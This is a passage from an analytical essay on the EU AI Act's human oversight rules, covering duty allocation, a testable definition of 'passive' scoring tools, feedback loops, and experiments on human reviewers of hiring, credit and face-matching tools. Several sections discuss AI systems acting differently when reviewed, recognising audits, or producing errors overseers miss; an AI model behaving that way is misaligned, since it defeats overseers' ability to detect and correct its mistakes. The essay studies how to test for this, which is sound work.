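| Software firm | Provider of a high-risk AI system | Manage risks; check data for bias; build in human oversight; assess its own conformity; register the agent | National authority |
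| Logistics company | Deployer | Assign competent overseers with real authority; monitor the agent; keep logs; inform candidates; explain significant decisions on request | National authority |

Only the duties in the model company's row apply in full before 2 December 2027. The software firm must already make sure applicants know they are chatting with an AI system. *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, by the Slovenian regulator AKOS, confirms that the Omnibus did not postpone this duty. The Act's bans on certain practices also apply. But if the agent misled a recruiter next spring, neither the software firm nor the employer would have breached Article 14, and the allocation premise would depend on the model company's work alone.

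The model company's work cannot cover everything, because its duties attach to the model and not to the model's use in hiring. The company can foresee that customers will build recruitment agents, and the Code calls for it to test the model in agent-like settings. It can hardly foresee that the software firm will instruct its agent to keep each recruiter's review under a minute, which might lead the agent to leave out anything that invites questions. Gardhouse and Oueslati say it is unclear how far a model provider must go in assessing "foreseeable" integrations. Chapter III fills this gap by requiring the software firm to manage the risks of the agent it has built.

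#### When Article 25 makes someone a provider

The software firm is a provider under the ordinary definition, without relying on Article 25, because it developed the agent and sells it under its own name. Adjusting the model with its own hiring data would not necessarily make the firm a provider of a general-purpose model too, since the European Commission's *General FAQ* says that not every modification or fine-tuning creates a new model.

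Article 25 matters more to the logistics company. A deployer takes on the provider's duties if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or repurposes a system so that it becomes high-risk. A modification is substantial if the provider did not foresee it in the original assessment and it affects compliance with the high-risk requirements, or if it changes the purpose that the provider assessed. Suppose the software firm designed its agent so that a recruiter approves every rejection, and the logistics company reconfigures it to send rejections by itself. The recruiter can no longer override a rejection before it reaches the candidate, so the logistics company has probably become the provider.

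An employer that uses a general office assistant to rank job applicants changes the assistant's purpose, unless the assistant was already high-risk under the Commission's draft classification guidelines. When a change of purpose makes another company the provider, the original provider must help it. Gardhouse and colleagues report that Article 25(2), as clarified by the Digital Omnibus, requires the original provider to share technical documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and allow targeted access for testing. A company would need all of these to find out whether an agent behaves differently under review. But the duty does not apply if the original provider has "clearly specified" that nobody should adapt its system for high-risk use, so cautious legal departments will be tempted to include that statement every time.

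#### What the software firm can find out

The software firm started from a model rather than someone else's finished system, so the help in Article 25(2) does not obviously extend to it. The firm depends mainly on the "good understanding" that Article 53 is meant to give it. Article 25(4), as adopted in 2024, also requires a high-risk provider and its component suppliers to agree in writing on the necessary information and technical access, but a firm of six people has little leverage over one of the world's largest AI companies.

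Gardhouse and colleagues consider the Article 53 duty underspecified. A model company could report good performance across many tasks, add a few general caveats, and leave its customer with few procedural means of getting more information. The company may well have tested whether the model evades oversight, since the Code requires it to consider the question. But the detailed results go into a report for the AI Office and the public gets only a high-level account, so the customer, which is the firm best placed to protect the recruiter, might never see them.

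This is the most damaging objection to the allocation premise, because it arises when both layers apply and everyone complies. The firm can run its own tests, choose a more forthcoming supplier, or complain to the AI Office if it suspects that the model company is breaking the rules. If none of this produces an agent that a recruiter can oversee, the firm is still responsible under Article 14.

#### Who enforces the rules

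In this example, the AI Office supervises the model company, while a national market surveillance authority supervises the software firm and the employer. This division would change if the model company sold its own recruitment agent, because the Digital Omnibus gave the AI Office exclusive competence over many systems whose provider also developed the underlying model. CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* adds that this includes providers in the same corporate group as the model's developer. The power has applied since 2 August 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation introducing AI Office's exclusive competence*.

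CADE's list of exceptions includes "certain high-risk AI systems listed in Annex III" but doesn't specify which ones. DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in the European Union* names law enforcement, border management, the judiciary and financial institutions as areas that stay with national authorities. Employment is not among them, so the AI Office would probably supervise a hiring agent made by the same company that trained its model. A bank's credit-scoring agent would stay with a national authority, even if the bank had trained the model itself.

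The split could make strategic behaviour harder to recognise. Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* notes that providers under the AI Office's exclusive competence report serious incidents directly to it. The small firm and similar firms in other countries would instead report to their national authorities, each describing what looks like a fault in its own product. The AI Office would have the model company's test results but might not see the pattern in those reports. Gardhouse and colleagues propose that the AI Office or another central body pool the information already collected under the Act. One body would then at least have both the reports about agents and the tests of the models they run on.

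## When a scoring tool is passive

Whether a scoring tool is passive depends on how the software behaves, so interpreting the Act cannot settle it. The theoretical argument that a tool is passive is strong for a traditional credit score, weaker once a vendor retrains the tool or chooses between versions of it, and weaker still if the tool is a language model.

### A definition someone could test

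Let *x* stand for the facts of a case, such as an applicant's debts and payment history. Let *o* stand for the oversight condition: who checks the output, how often, and with what power to intervene. Let *y* be the tool's output. The tool is passive if, for every case and every oversight condition,

*P*(*y* | *x*, *o*) = *P*(*y* | *x*).

Under this formula, a tool is passive if, once you know the file, knowing how closely people are watching doesn't help you predict the score. The formula uses probabilities because some tools, including language models, can return different scores for the same file on different runs. Such a tool is still passive if the distribution of its scores for the same file is the same with and without a reviewer.

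Here *x* covers only the facts about the applicant, though the tool may receive other information. Suppose a bank adds a field to each file showing whether it is marked for audit. That field belongs to *o*, because if it belonged to *x*, a tool that scored audited files more leniently would count as passive, which would defeat the purpose of the definition.

The definition applies to one version of a tool at a time, so every version of an adaptive tool might pass.

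### What strategic behaviour would require

A tool can fail this definition without being strategic. A bug might round scores differently on the reviewers' screen, for example. For a tool to choose its scores in the light of how overseers will respond, four conditions have to hold:

1. Information about the oversight reaches the tool.
2. The tool's outputs can vary with that information.
3. Training has favoured outputs for their later consequences, such as whether a reviewer lets them stand.
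4. The outputs give the tool a means of changing what overseers do.

Any credit score meets the fourth condition, because the bank buys it to influence loan decisions. An argument that the score is passive therefore has to rely on the other three conditions.

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) offers a related test. It defines agents as systems that would adapt their policy (their rule for choosing actions) if their actions influenced the world in a different way. This sense of "agent" is broader than the one in "recruitment agent" and covers systems that use no tools and take only one step. For example, an existing thermostat would not adapt if someone altered the heater so that it cooled the room, so it is not an agent. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the heater, so the thermostat together with its design process counts as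 one. Kenton and colleagues say the same of most AI trained by trial and error, because the training process adapts but the finished policy is frozen and generally does not.

The same is true of a credit-scoring tool. Suppose loan officers began to reject every prediction of a risk below 5% as too good to be true. The software would keep making such predictions until someone rebuilt it.

Kenton and colleagues also model a system whose decisions a person can override, and conclude that such a system would generally pursue its objective poorly if it ignored what is known about the override. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) shows, for several common algorithms, that whether the trained policy takes overrides into account depends on the training method. Nothing in the training of a standard credit score favours taking overrides into account,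 because developers fit the score to old loans whose outcomes they already know, and its later outputs can't change those outcomes.

### A scorecard with numbers

Many credit scores come from logistic regression, a statistical method that turns a weighted sum into a probability. Take an invented scorecard with three inputs. *D* is the applicant's debt as a share of annual income, *M* is the number of missed payments in the past two years, and *G* is 1 if the applicant has had a gap between jobs and 0 otherwise. The scorecard first computes

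*z* = −3 + 2*D* + 0.7*M* + 1.2*G*

and then converts *z* into a probability of default:

*p* = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ).

The loan officer's applicant owes 40% of a year's income, has missed no payments and has a gap between jobs. So *z* = −3 + 0.8 + 0 + 1.2 = −1, and *p* is about 26.9%. The bank's cut-off is 20%, so the software recommends refusal. Without the gap, *z* would be −2.2 and *p* about 10%. The officer reads the payslips, concludes that the gap is harmless, and grants the loan.

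The next morning, another applicant with an identical file also scores 26.9%, because the officer's override changed one decision but not the weights. The formula has no term for oversight, so the first and second conditions both fail, and anyone who can read the weights can confirm this without an experiment. But the scorecard will make the same mistake about every harmless job gap, and an officer will have to catch it each time.

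Despite Annex III, the Act may not cover this scorecard, because logistic regression may not count as AI. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *Financial sector sees last-minute disagreements over EU’s definition of AI system* that a dispute between Commission departments over this question had delayed official guidance. The resulting *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (European Commission, 2025) exclude systems that improve or speed up established optimisation methods, "such as linear or logistic regression methods". Tech Policy Press' *EU's AI Act* calls this contradictory, since recital 12 lists the capability to infer as a key characteristic of AI. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties' *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity* argues that logistic regression remains within the Act when it is used in decisions about people.

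ICCL probably has the better argument on credit. A scorecard estimates the risk of lending to someone rather than improving an optimisation method. Its developers also fit it to labelled examples, which is one of the techniques the same guidelines list as making a system AI. But the guidelines do not bind the courts, and lenders disagree. The *Joint Industry Statement on AI Definition* (2024), signed by the European Banking Federation (EBF) and others, states that credit scores rely mostly on traditional techniques without the "dynamic learning capabilities" of true AI. If the lenders are right, the defence loses its best example, because Article 14 would not cover the most clearly passive tools. The tools it did cover would mostly be harder to inspect.

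### Applicants who game the score

People may respond strategically to a passive tool. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) models this as a game between Jury, who publishes a rule for accepting or rejecting people, and Contestant, who knows the rule and can change his own features at a cost. Acceptance is worth 1 to Contestant and rejection −1, so he changes his features to gain acceptance whenever he can do so at a cost below 2. In the paper's opening example, a school selects pupils partly by the number of books at home, which correlates with success, and parents fill the attic with books nobody reads.

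On the invented scorecard, an applicant with a 26.9% risk could move half of her debt into her partner's name. *D* would fall from 0.4 to 0.2, *z* to −1.4 and *p* to 19.8%, just below the cut-off. She would be no more likely to repay, so her file would be a worse guide to her risk. The scorecard would still be passive, because the altered file would get 19.8% whoever was checking.

Hardt and colleagues note that concern about gaming is a common reason for keeping scoring rules secret. They consider secrecy unreliable, because outsiders can often work out a rule from its decisions. Secrecy could also hinder the loan officer, who needs to know roughly how a score is produced to interpret it as Article 14 requires. Later papers such as *Strategic Classification Made Practical* (2021) and *Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement* (2025) use the same kind of game with loans as an example,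 and the strategic response again comes from the people the tool assesses.

### Predictions that change what they predict

A score can also affect the outcome it forecasts. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a bank that sees a high risk of default and charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. If the bank then retrains its model on the results, it is using defaults that its own forecasts helped to cause.

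Perdomo and colleagues use the example of a coin whose bias depends partly on the forecast. For a credit version, with invented and unrealistically high numbers, suppose a group of borrowers would default 60% of the time if the forecast had no effect, and each percentage point by which the forecast exceeds 50% adds a fifth of a point to the real default rate. The first model forecasts 60%, which raises the real rate to 62%. The retrained model forecasts 62%, which raises it to 62.4%. The process settles at 62.5%, where forecast and outcome agree. Perdomo and colleagues call such a model "performatively stable", and they prove that retraining reaches a stable point if the error measure is suitably well behaved and small changes in the model have only small effects on the data.

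In this example, a forecast of 66.7% would have a smaller average squared error than the stable forecast (0.2333 compared with 0.2344), even though only 63.3% of borrowers would actually default. The exaggerated forecast pushes more borrowers into default, which makes their behaviour slightly easier to predict. Ordinary retraining does not find this forecast, because each round treats the latest data as given. A process that compared models by their errors after deployment could find it, and would then favour a model because of the harm it caused.

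### Retraining on overseers' decisions

The same mathematics can describe a tool that learns from the people who oversee it. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, assumes that the outcomes used for retraining combine a "stable signal", which does not depend on the model, with the influence of the model now in use. Suppose a vendor retrains a hiring tool every quarter on recruiters' ratings, and each rating is 30% the recruiter's own judgement and 70% the score on the screen. Hardt's update rule then becomes

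new score = 0.3 × recruiter's judgement + 0.7 × old score.

Each quarter, the gap between the tool's scores and the recruiters' judgement shrinks to 70% of its previous size, so about 24% of it is left after a year. If the recruiters give the tool a weight of 95%, about 81% is left. If they defer to it completely, the gap doesn't shrink.

Retraining of this kind lets the tool learn from its overseers' corrections, but recruiters may rely on it so heavily that they give it little to learn from. Their corrections can also be consistent but wrong. If the recruiters share a prejudice, the tool will converge on it.

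Hardt proves that retraining can stabilize even when the model's influence is much stronger than the signal, if the developer adds a large enough penalty on extreme predictions. But he assumes that every kind of case keeps appearing in the data. A bank that refuses everyone with a job gap never learns which of them would have repaid, so the loan officer's overrides may be its only evidence that the scorecard is wrong.

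### Choosing models that people seldom override

In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) studied when a learning system starts to exploit its influence on future data. They define auto-induced distributional shift as a change in a system's inputs caused by its own outputs. A system that can cause this shift can reduce its errors by predicting better or by making the world easier to predict. They call the incentive to do the latter "hidden" if the system learns as though it were absent.

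In one of their tests, a program predicts two random numbers that both average zero, so the best prediction for each is zero. The experimenters added a loophole in which a prediction above 0.5 for one number makes the other less variable in the next round, which reduces later errors. With ordinary training, the program did not learn to use the loophole. They then trained many copies in parallel and repeatedly replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. With large populations, the programs often learned to use the loophole, although the measure of error had not changed. Moving the copies between environments largely prevented this, but the same remedy did not work well in a simulated news recommender.

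These were toy environments, and a credit vendor probably compares far fewer versions. But vendors do choose between versions, and a low override rate is a tempting measure of quality. In the following example, which uses invented numbers, loan officers review every score, override each error they notice, and never override a correct score.

| Per 1,000 applicants | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
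| Wrong recommendations | 80 | 120 |
| Errors that officers notice and override | 60 | 24 |
| Override rate | 6% | 2.4% |
| Wrong decisions left after review | 20 | 96 |

Version A makes obvious mistakes, such as penalising job gaps that the payslips explain. Version B's mistakes look plausible, perhaps because it relies on the same first impressions as the officers. A vendor that selected for a low override rate would choose B, and the bank would end up with almost five times as many wrong decisions as with A. If the vendor selected this way every quarter, the tool could drift towards the errors that officers miss.

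Both versions are passive, because each gives a file the same score whether or not an officer will read it. This makes the problem fairly easy to detect. If the bank picked 100 of version B's final decisions at random and investigated them thoroughly, it should expect to find about ten wrong. A strategic system that recognised the audit could produce a sample with no errors and then go back to making them.

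### What Article 15(4) covers

Article 15(4) of the Act, on robustness, covers feedback loops. According to the European Commission's *Article 15*, it applies to high-risk systems that "continue to learn" after they reach the market or go into service. Providers must develop these systems to eliminate or reduce, as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence the input for future operations. A credit model that updates itself on defaults caused by its own interest rates is a clear example of such a loop.

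The duty fits less well when a vendor retrains and reissues the tool each quarter, for the same reason that such a tool may fall outside recital 12's description of adaptiveness. Version B in the table is even harder to fit within the wording, because it learns nothing after release and the vendor only selects it.

The same paragraph of the AI Act also requires high-risk systems, whether or not they learn, to be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies, particularly those that arise from interaction with people. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) finds shortcomings in these provisions and interprets robustness and cybersecurity as resilience against "performance disruptions". Nobody at the bank would see a falling override rate as a disruption. Gaming by applicants is also hard to fit under these provisions.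 Article 15(5) concerns unauthorised third parties who exploit a system's vulnerabilities, which hardly describes someone who lawfully moves a debt before applying for a loan.

### Goals, and dishonest providers

None of these effects requires the tool to have a goal concerning its overseers. Applicants game the score for their own reasons, the bank's interest rates cause the default that the tool forecast, and the vendor's selection rule favours version B. The Act's definition of an AI system refers to "objectives", but in its guidelines the European Commission counts optimising a cost function as one. The scorecard's objective in that sense is to fit past defaults as closely as possible, which does not involve loan officers.

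But a provider can have goals concerning overseers and still sell a passive tool. Suppose a vendor earns a commission on every loan and knows that officers rarely question a predicted risk below 15%. It could lower its estimates so that most applicants fall below 15%. The officers' habit would then act like Jury's rule in *Strategic Classification*, and the vendor, like Contestant, would adjust the numbers to get past it. The tool would still return the same score for the same file, whether or not anyone was watching. As with the thermostat, the software would not be an agent in Kenton and colleagues' sense, but the software and the vendor together would be. An auditor could expose the vendor by comparing the forecasts with actual defaults, because the audited files would contain the same lowered estimates as the rest.

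The vendor could also add a line of code that recognises the auditor's account and sends accurate scores only to that account. That tool would not be passive, even if the rest of it were a three-input formula. A simple design makes passivity easy to check but does not guarantee it, and a loan officer who sees only the score cannot check it.

### A language model asked only for a score

Suppose the bank replaces its scorecard with a language model, pastes in the applicant's file and asks only for a default probability. The loan officer still sees the same kind of number, and the system is still a scoring tool under the scope premise. But the bank can no longer establish that the system is passive by reading its formula.

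The file and the instructions reach the model as one stretch of text, any part of which can affect its output. If the instructions mention that a compliance team reviews every score, or if the file looks like an invented test case, the model has received information about oversight. The first two conditions for strategic behaviour are then easy to meet, even if the model is frozen. Kenton and colleagues observe that people can simply be told that consequences have changed, whereas a frozen policy would need retraining. A language model does not fit neatly into either group, because a sentence in its instructions can change what it does even when its weights are frozen.

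Whether the third condition holds depends on how the system is trained. In the guidelines, the European Commission distinguishes learning to predict the next token from reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to earn a reward. Next-token prediction does not directly reward a model for getting past a reviewer, although a model that imitates human writing may also imitate how people write when they expect an inspection. Reinforcement learning can directly reward getting past a reviewer if the reward depends on a grader's approval. Krueger and colleagues warn that any system trained with human feedback might improve its results by changing people's preferences to ones that are easier to satisfy.

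A model that outputs a single number has few ways to influence the officer, but near the cut-off a small change in that number can change the outcome. An applicant with a predicted risk of 19% gets a loan, while one with 21% is refused unless the officer intervenes. If the bank also asked the model to explain its score, the explanation would give the model many more ways to influence the officer's decision.

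The bank could test for passivity by submitting the same file many times, adding a notice of human review to a random half of the runs, and comparing the two sets of scores. A consistent difference would show that the model is not passive, but it would not be enough to show strategy, because the word "review" might simply make the model's estimates more cautious. A shift that matched what reviewers were likely to do would be evidence of strategy, for example if the model gave lower risk estimates only when the notice described reviewers who seldom question low ones. The bank could also sensibly remove every mention of oversight from the instructions, but the applicant's file might still look like a test.

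## Experiments on people overseeing scoring tools

If the bank keeps its old scorecard, Article 14's assumption of a passive system is correct, and applicants depend on loan officers to catch the scorecard's mistakes. Researchers have tested people in this position, mostly in hiring and face matching and much less in lending. They found that people who oversee passive tools miss many errors and overturn many correct outputs.

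### Measuring automation bias

To measure automation bias, people's tendency to rely on a system by default, an experimenter needs cases with known answers and advice with a known error rate. Participants decide some cases alone and some with the advice. The experimenter then compares their decisions with and without it, separately for cases where the advice is right and cases where it is wrong. If people do worse with wrong advice than with none, the advice has misled them.

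Fysh and Bindemann (2018), in *Human–Computer Interaction in Face Matching*, applied this idea to passport control. Observers compared pairs of faces that already carried an on-screen label, such as "same identity". Most of the labels were correct. In all three experiments, observers were less accurate on the wrongly labelled pairs.

People can also make the opposite mistake of rejecting good advice, which researchers call algorithm aversion. A hypothetical loan officer working alone decides 75 of 100 files correctly, whatever the tool would have advised. When she sees the tool's advice, she accepts 90% of its correct advice and rejects half of its wrong advice.

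| Correct decisions per 100 files | Tool that is right 80% of the time | Tool that is right 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Officer alone | 75 | 75 |
| Tool alone | 80 | 95 |
| Officer with the tool's advice | 82 | 88 |

With both tools, her accuracy on the files they get wrong drops from 75% to 50%, which shows automation bias. Still, she and the weaker tool do better together than either does alone. With the stronger tool, she makes the results worse overall, mostly by overturning correct advice.

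Figures for automation bias are therefore easy to misread. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* cites an experiment by Wang and colleagues (2023) in which 40 clinicians read knee scans. Automation bias accounted for 45.5% of the errors they made with AI assistance. We can't tell from that percentage alone whether they made more errors with the AI than without it.

### Hiring and lending

The European Commission's own research service, the Joint Research Centre (JRC), ran the experiment that bears most directly on the defence. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues asked 1,411 human-resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany to choose between two applicants, 12 times each. The applicants came from a group of 528 volunteers who had earlier added up numbers against the clock, which stood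 in for a job, and played a game in which they could repay or keep borrowed money, which stood in for a loan. The professionals' pay depended on how an applicant they chose had done.

About a third of the professionals decided alone. The rest saw grades from a random forest, a statistical model that combines many decision trees. A "fair" version of the model ignored gender and nationality, while a "generic" version used both and strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. Neither version could respond to the people reviewing its grades, so the experiment was close to the ideal case for Article 14.

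The professionals were equally likely to follow the fair tool and the generic, discriminatory one, but they did not follow either closely. Even when a tool graded one applicant two steps higher than the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Gaudeul and colleagues call this algorithm aversion rather than automation bias. Yet the generic tool still affected who was chosen. Professionals working without a tool favoured women, those with the fair tool showed no gender preference, and those with the generic tool favoured men. Evidently, a tool can produce discrimination even when people rarely defer to it, provided it always favours the same group.

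The researchers had warned participants that the generic tool took gender and nationality into account and that relying on it could lead them to discriminate. Under Article 14, overseers should also understand a tool's limitations, but here that knowledge did not make participants resist the worse tool. In its summary of the experiment, EU Policy Lab (2025) concludes that human oversight alone is "insufficient to prevent discrimination".

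Most participants would have earned more by always following the advice, whichever tool gave it. This result probably makes the tools look slightly better than they are, because they were trained on data from the same applicants the professionals later judged. In follow-up interviews, 13 participants said they saw themselves as representing their employer, and they were reluctant to challenge its guidelines. They also wanted clearer guidance on when to override the advice, and feedback on whether their decisions had been right.

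*No Thoughts Just AI*, a University of Washington study by Wilson, Sim and colleagues, found much closer agreement with biased advice. It analysed 1,526 rounds of CV screening by 528 people in the United States, recruited online. In each round, a participant had four minutes to pick three of five candidates for interview. Two candidates were White, two were Black, Asian or Hispanic, and all four were about equally qualified. The fifth was clearly unsuitable and served as an attention check. The team simulated the AI's recommendations so that it could set their level of racial bias, and it based the moderate level on how real language models had ranked CVs. The results for high-status jobs, such as construction manager, were as follows.

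| Simulated advice | Advice favouring White candidates | Estimated chance that a participant favoured White candidates |
|---|---|---|
| None | n/a | 49% |
| Balanced | 50% | 49% |
| Moderate bias towards White candidates | 74% | 75% |
| Extreme bias towards White candidates | 100% | 90% |
| Moderate bias against White candidates | 26% | 25% |
| Extreme bias against White candidates | 0% | 9% |

Participants resisted only the extreme bias, and only slightly. Those who later described the recommendations as poor had often followed them anyway.

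Several differences might explain why the JRC's professionals were harder to sway. They had received warnings, had experience and had money at stake, and their applicants differed in visible ways. In the Washington experiment, the serious candidates were so evenly matched that people could let the advice decide without ending up with a worse candidate.

This exposes a weakness in case-by-case oversight that more attentive recruiters would not fix. A recruiter who fills three posts with an unbiased tool has a one-in-eight chance of seeing it favour White candidates every time. Three results like that are weak evidence of bias, and many overseers will see no more than three. Someone who could compare hundreds of recommendations would easily notice if a tool favoured one group 74% of the time.

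*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes an older experiment in which a risk score did not make people's decisions more accurate and sometimes widened the racial disparity in them, because participants anchored on the number. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2022) argued that the evidence did not support these oversight policies. He proposed that institutions should instead have to justify and evaluate an algorithm and submit it to democratic review.

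### Face matching

Face matching gives cleaner measurements because the experimenter knows whether two photographs show the same person. *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams* reports that the average person is wrong 10–30% of the time on standard tests with unfamiliar faces, while many modern systems are right more than 99.9% of the time. The invented loan officer's results suggest what happens when such a person supervises such a system, and experiments mostly support this.

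Mueller, Hancock and colleagues (2024), in *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches*, gave people the actual output of a system that made no mistakes on the test. None of the participants was as accurate as the system. Those who saw only its verdict were as accurate as those who saw its similarity score, but they leaned towards answering "match" and were overconfident about difficult pairs. In *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, a simulated system helped people most when they had least time. They still tended to follow its wrong labels and did worse than the system alone, even though the experimenters had told them its true accuracy.

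*Trust in automation* reports that people who trusted automation more gained more from the system's help. This is awkward for Article 14, because deferring to a system that is nearly always right raises average accuracy, and a warning against over-reliance could lower it. But a person whom the system wrongly matches to a suspect needs an overseer who doubts the match. Article 14 is meant to reduce risks to people's rights, and a deployer could reasonably accept some loss of average accuracy to do that.

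#### Catching false matches

The best recent evidence in favour of oversight comes from Edakoth, Howard and colleagues (2026), in *Detection of false positives by human reviewers*. They showed 801 untrained reviewers pairs of different people whom four commercial algorithms would wrongly match. Each reviewer judged 12 pairs, nine of which showed different people. Reviewers wrongly accepted 8.5% of the false matches from the lowest security setting and 21% of those from the highest, so they caught about four in five of the hardest errors.

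As a trade-off, they accepted only 67% of the true matches. The large share of false pairs may have encouraged them to answer "different", and "I am not sure" counted as a rejection. Reviewers also didn't see the algorithm's decision, so the experiment measured whether people can spot these errors at all. A border guard who knows that the system has declared a match might find them harder to spot.

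Edakoth and colleagues warn that stricter settings make review less effective. They overstate the decline in their discussion, writing that detection "dropped by more than half", when it fell from 91.5% to 79%. Stricter settings would still leave fewer false matches undetected overall. In a million comparisons of different people, an algorithm with a false-match rate of one in 1,000 would produce 1,000 false matches, and reviewers would miss roughly 90 of them at the detection rate found in the experiment. At one in 100,000, it would produce ten and reviewers would miss two or three.

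The four algorithms had similar accuracy, but reviewers missed nearly twice as many errors from some as from others. This matters for Article 14 because a provider that compared algorithms only by error rate could choose the one whose errors are hardest to spot.

The figures also allow a rough check on the rule that two people must separately confirm a remote biometric identification. If two reviewers' errors were independent, the pair would jointly accept about 4% of false matches at the strictest setting, compared with 21% for one reviewer, but would also confirm only 45% of true matches. Real reviewers' errors are unlikely to be independent, because a close lookalike tends to fool many people. *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition* reports a finding by Dowsett and colleagues that working in pairs improves face matching, but by less than independent errors would predict, or only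 up to the level of the better partner. The Act's two reviewers have to work separately, so the comparison is imperfect, but it suggests that they would jointly accept between 4% and 21% of false matches.

### Designs that improve oversight

How well oversight works may depend largely on when the overseer sees the tool's output. *Unlocking the power of partnership* (Phillips, Jeckeln and colleagues, 2025) reanalysed data from 73 people, including 27 professional face examiners, who had rated 84 pairs of photographs without seeing a machine's answer. It averaged each person's ratings with the machine's and measured accuracy on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

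Averaging a person's ratings with the machine's helped when the two were about equally accurate, or when the person's accuracy was lower by up to 0.092. For example, a person who scored 0.855 could improve on a machine that scored 0.947, probably because the two made different mistakes. Including people who were further behind usually lowered accuracy. When the researchers averaged only the ratings of people within the gap with the machine's, and used the machine alone for the rest, accuracy rose to 0.969 on average. They chose the cut-off using the same data, so the gain might be smaller elsewhere.

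A bank could copy part of this by having the loan officer record her own estimate before she opens the score. It would also need to know how accurate she is. That is harder to measure than in face matching, because the bank never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. Averaging her estimate with the score also gives her judgement less weight, so the bank would still have to let her overrule the combined result to meet Article 14.

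In a non-binding guide to Article 14, Spain's AI supervisory agency (AESIA, 2025) recommends a "forced error mode", in which the system deliberately produces wrong outputs to test whether the people overseeing it rely on it too much. If a bank planted 50 wrong scores and its officers caught 30, it could estimate directly that they catch 60% of errors of that kind. It couldn't estimate this from the override rate, which is low both when the tool is good and when the officers are inattentive. The bank would have to withdraw the planted scores before they affected anyone. It would also tend to plant errors that it already knew how to recognise, so the test might miss the plausible mistakes that officers find hardest to catch.

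The evidence that training helps is weaker. Some participants in the Washington experiment took an implicit association test, a timed sorting task that employers use in bias training, before they screened CVs. They were generally more likely than the other participants to choose candidates who defied racial stereotypes, by up to 13%, but no comparison between individual groups was statistically significant. An employer should want a follow-up experiment before relying on this result.

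*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) proposes a division of labour suited to bias spread over many decisions. In its hiring example, a manager judges whether the tool is suitable for each applicant, a technician monitors its performance across groups, and a compliance officer investigates possible unfairness. The technician could notice the 74% tilt that no single recruiter would see. This is close to Green's institutional oversight, but it also keeps a person on each case.

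### Limits of the experiments

These tasks are short. Most of Edakoth and colleagues' reviewers finished within ten minutes, while a loan officer may use the same scorecard for years and could grow complacent or learn where it goes wrong. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* reports Stevenson's 2018 finding that judges in Kentucky adjusted to a risk tool's recommendations but later drifted back towards their earlier habits. A single session may therefore be a poor guide to how people behave after a year.

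The stakes are also artificial. A participant who overrides a tool risks a few euros at most, but an employee may risk her reputation. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a paper from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), notes that operators may not dare to override a system in case it later proves right. Experiments with volunteers could therefore overstate how often employees would intervene, though real consequences might also make people more careful.

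Mismatches are also far more common in the laboratory. *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming* notes that half the pairs in face-matching experiments are usually mismatches, although false documents are rare at real borders. Earlier experiments gave conflicting results on whether people miss a larger share of mismatches when they are rare. Mueller and colleagues used 10% mismatches, which is more realistic but probably still far above the rate at a border.

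None of these experiments involved a strategic system. The experimenters either fixed the advice in advance or took it from a tool that could not react to the participants. We cannot infer from the results how often people would catch a system that tailored its errors to them, though it would be surprising if they did better than these participants.

### When the assumption is correct and oversight still fails

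These experiments are consistent with the Act's assumption that the tools are passive, but that assumption alone doesn't show that a loan officer will catch a tool's mistakes. The JRC's random forests were passive, and professionals who knew one of them was biased still let it influence their choices. A defender of the Act would also need to show that people catch such mistakes, and the evidence for that is mixed at best.

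The reasons for the failures do support the defence of Article 14 against critics who want it to assume strategic systems. Participants anchored on the advice, preferred applicants like themselves, put their employer's interests first or had no feedback to learn from. A law written for strategic systems would fix none of these problems at a bank that uses a scorecard. For scoring tools, the law should address the people and the institution around them, and Article 14 at least partly does. It explicitly mentions automation bias, and *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) describes this in its subtitle as an attempt to "de-bias" human oversight.

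Walter (2023) was therefore too harsh when he wrote that the Act gives no consideration to human error in supervision. But his proposal is stronger than a duty to keep overseers aware of their bias. He would use human monitors only where someone has shown that they prevent harm in the case at hand. Under that rule, the bank would have to test its officers before counting them as a safeguard.

Article 14 also addresses only part of the problem, because its duties fall mainly on the provider. A software firm can display a similarity score, build in a forced error mode and choose an algorithm whose mistakes people can see, but it can't give a loan officer enough time for each file or protect her from a manager who dislikes overrides. The bank is responsible for those under its separate duties as deployer.

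Passivity still matters a great deal for fixing oversight. A scorecard behaves the same way during a test as afterwards, so a bank that finds its officers catch only 60% of planted errors can change how they work and test them again.

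## Tests of language models in hiring, credit and agent tasks

A bank that replaces its scorecard with a language model can't assume that the model will behave the same way during a test as afterwards. Researchers have run many experiments on language models as CV screeners and a few on language models as credit assessors. The models often turn out to be biased, erratic or easy to manipulate. A passive system can have all of these faults too, so although critics of Article 14 could cite almost any of these experiments, the faults don't show that a model isn't passive.

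Suppose a language model ranks an applicant fourth for a job, and the employer interviews the top three. If she would have come second under a different name, the model is biased. If she would have come second on a rerun, it is unstable. If a hidden sentence in her CV would have moved her up to second, outsiders can manipulate it. The assumption that the system is passive is in doubt only if she would have come second while someone was reviewing the rankings.

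### Bias between groups

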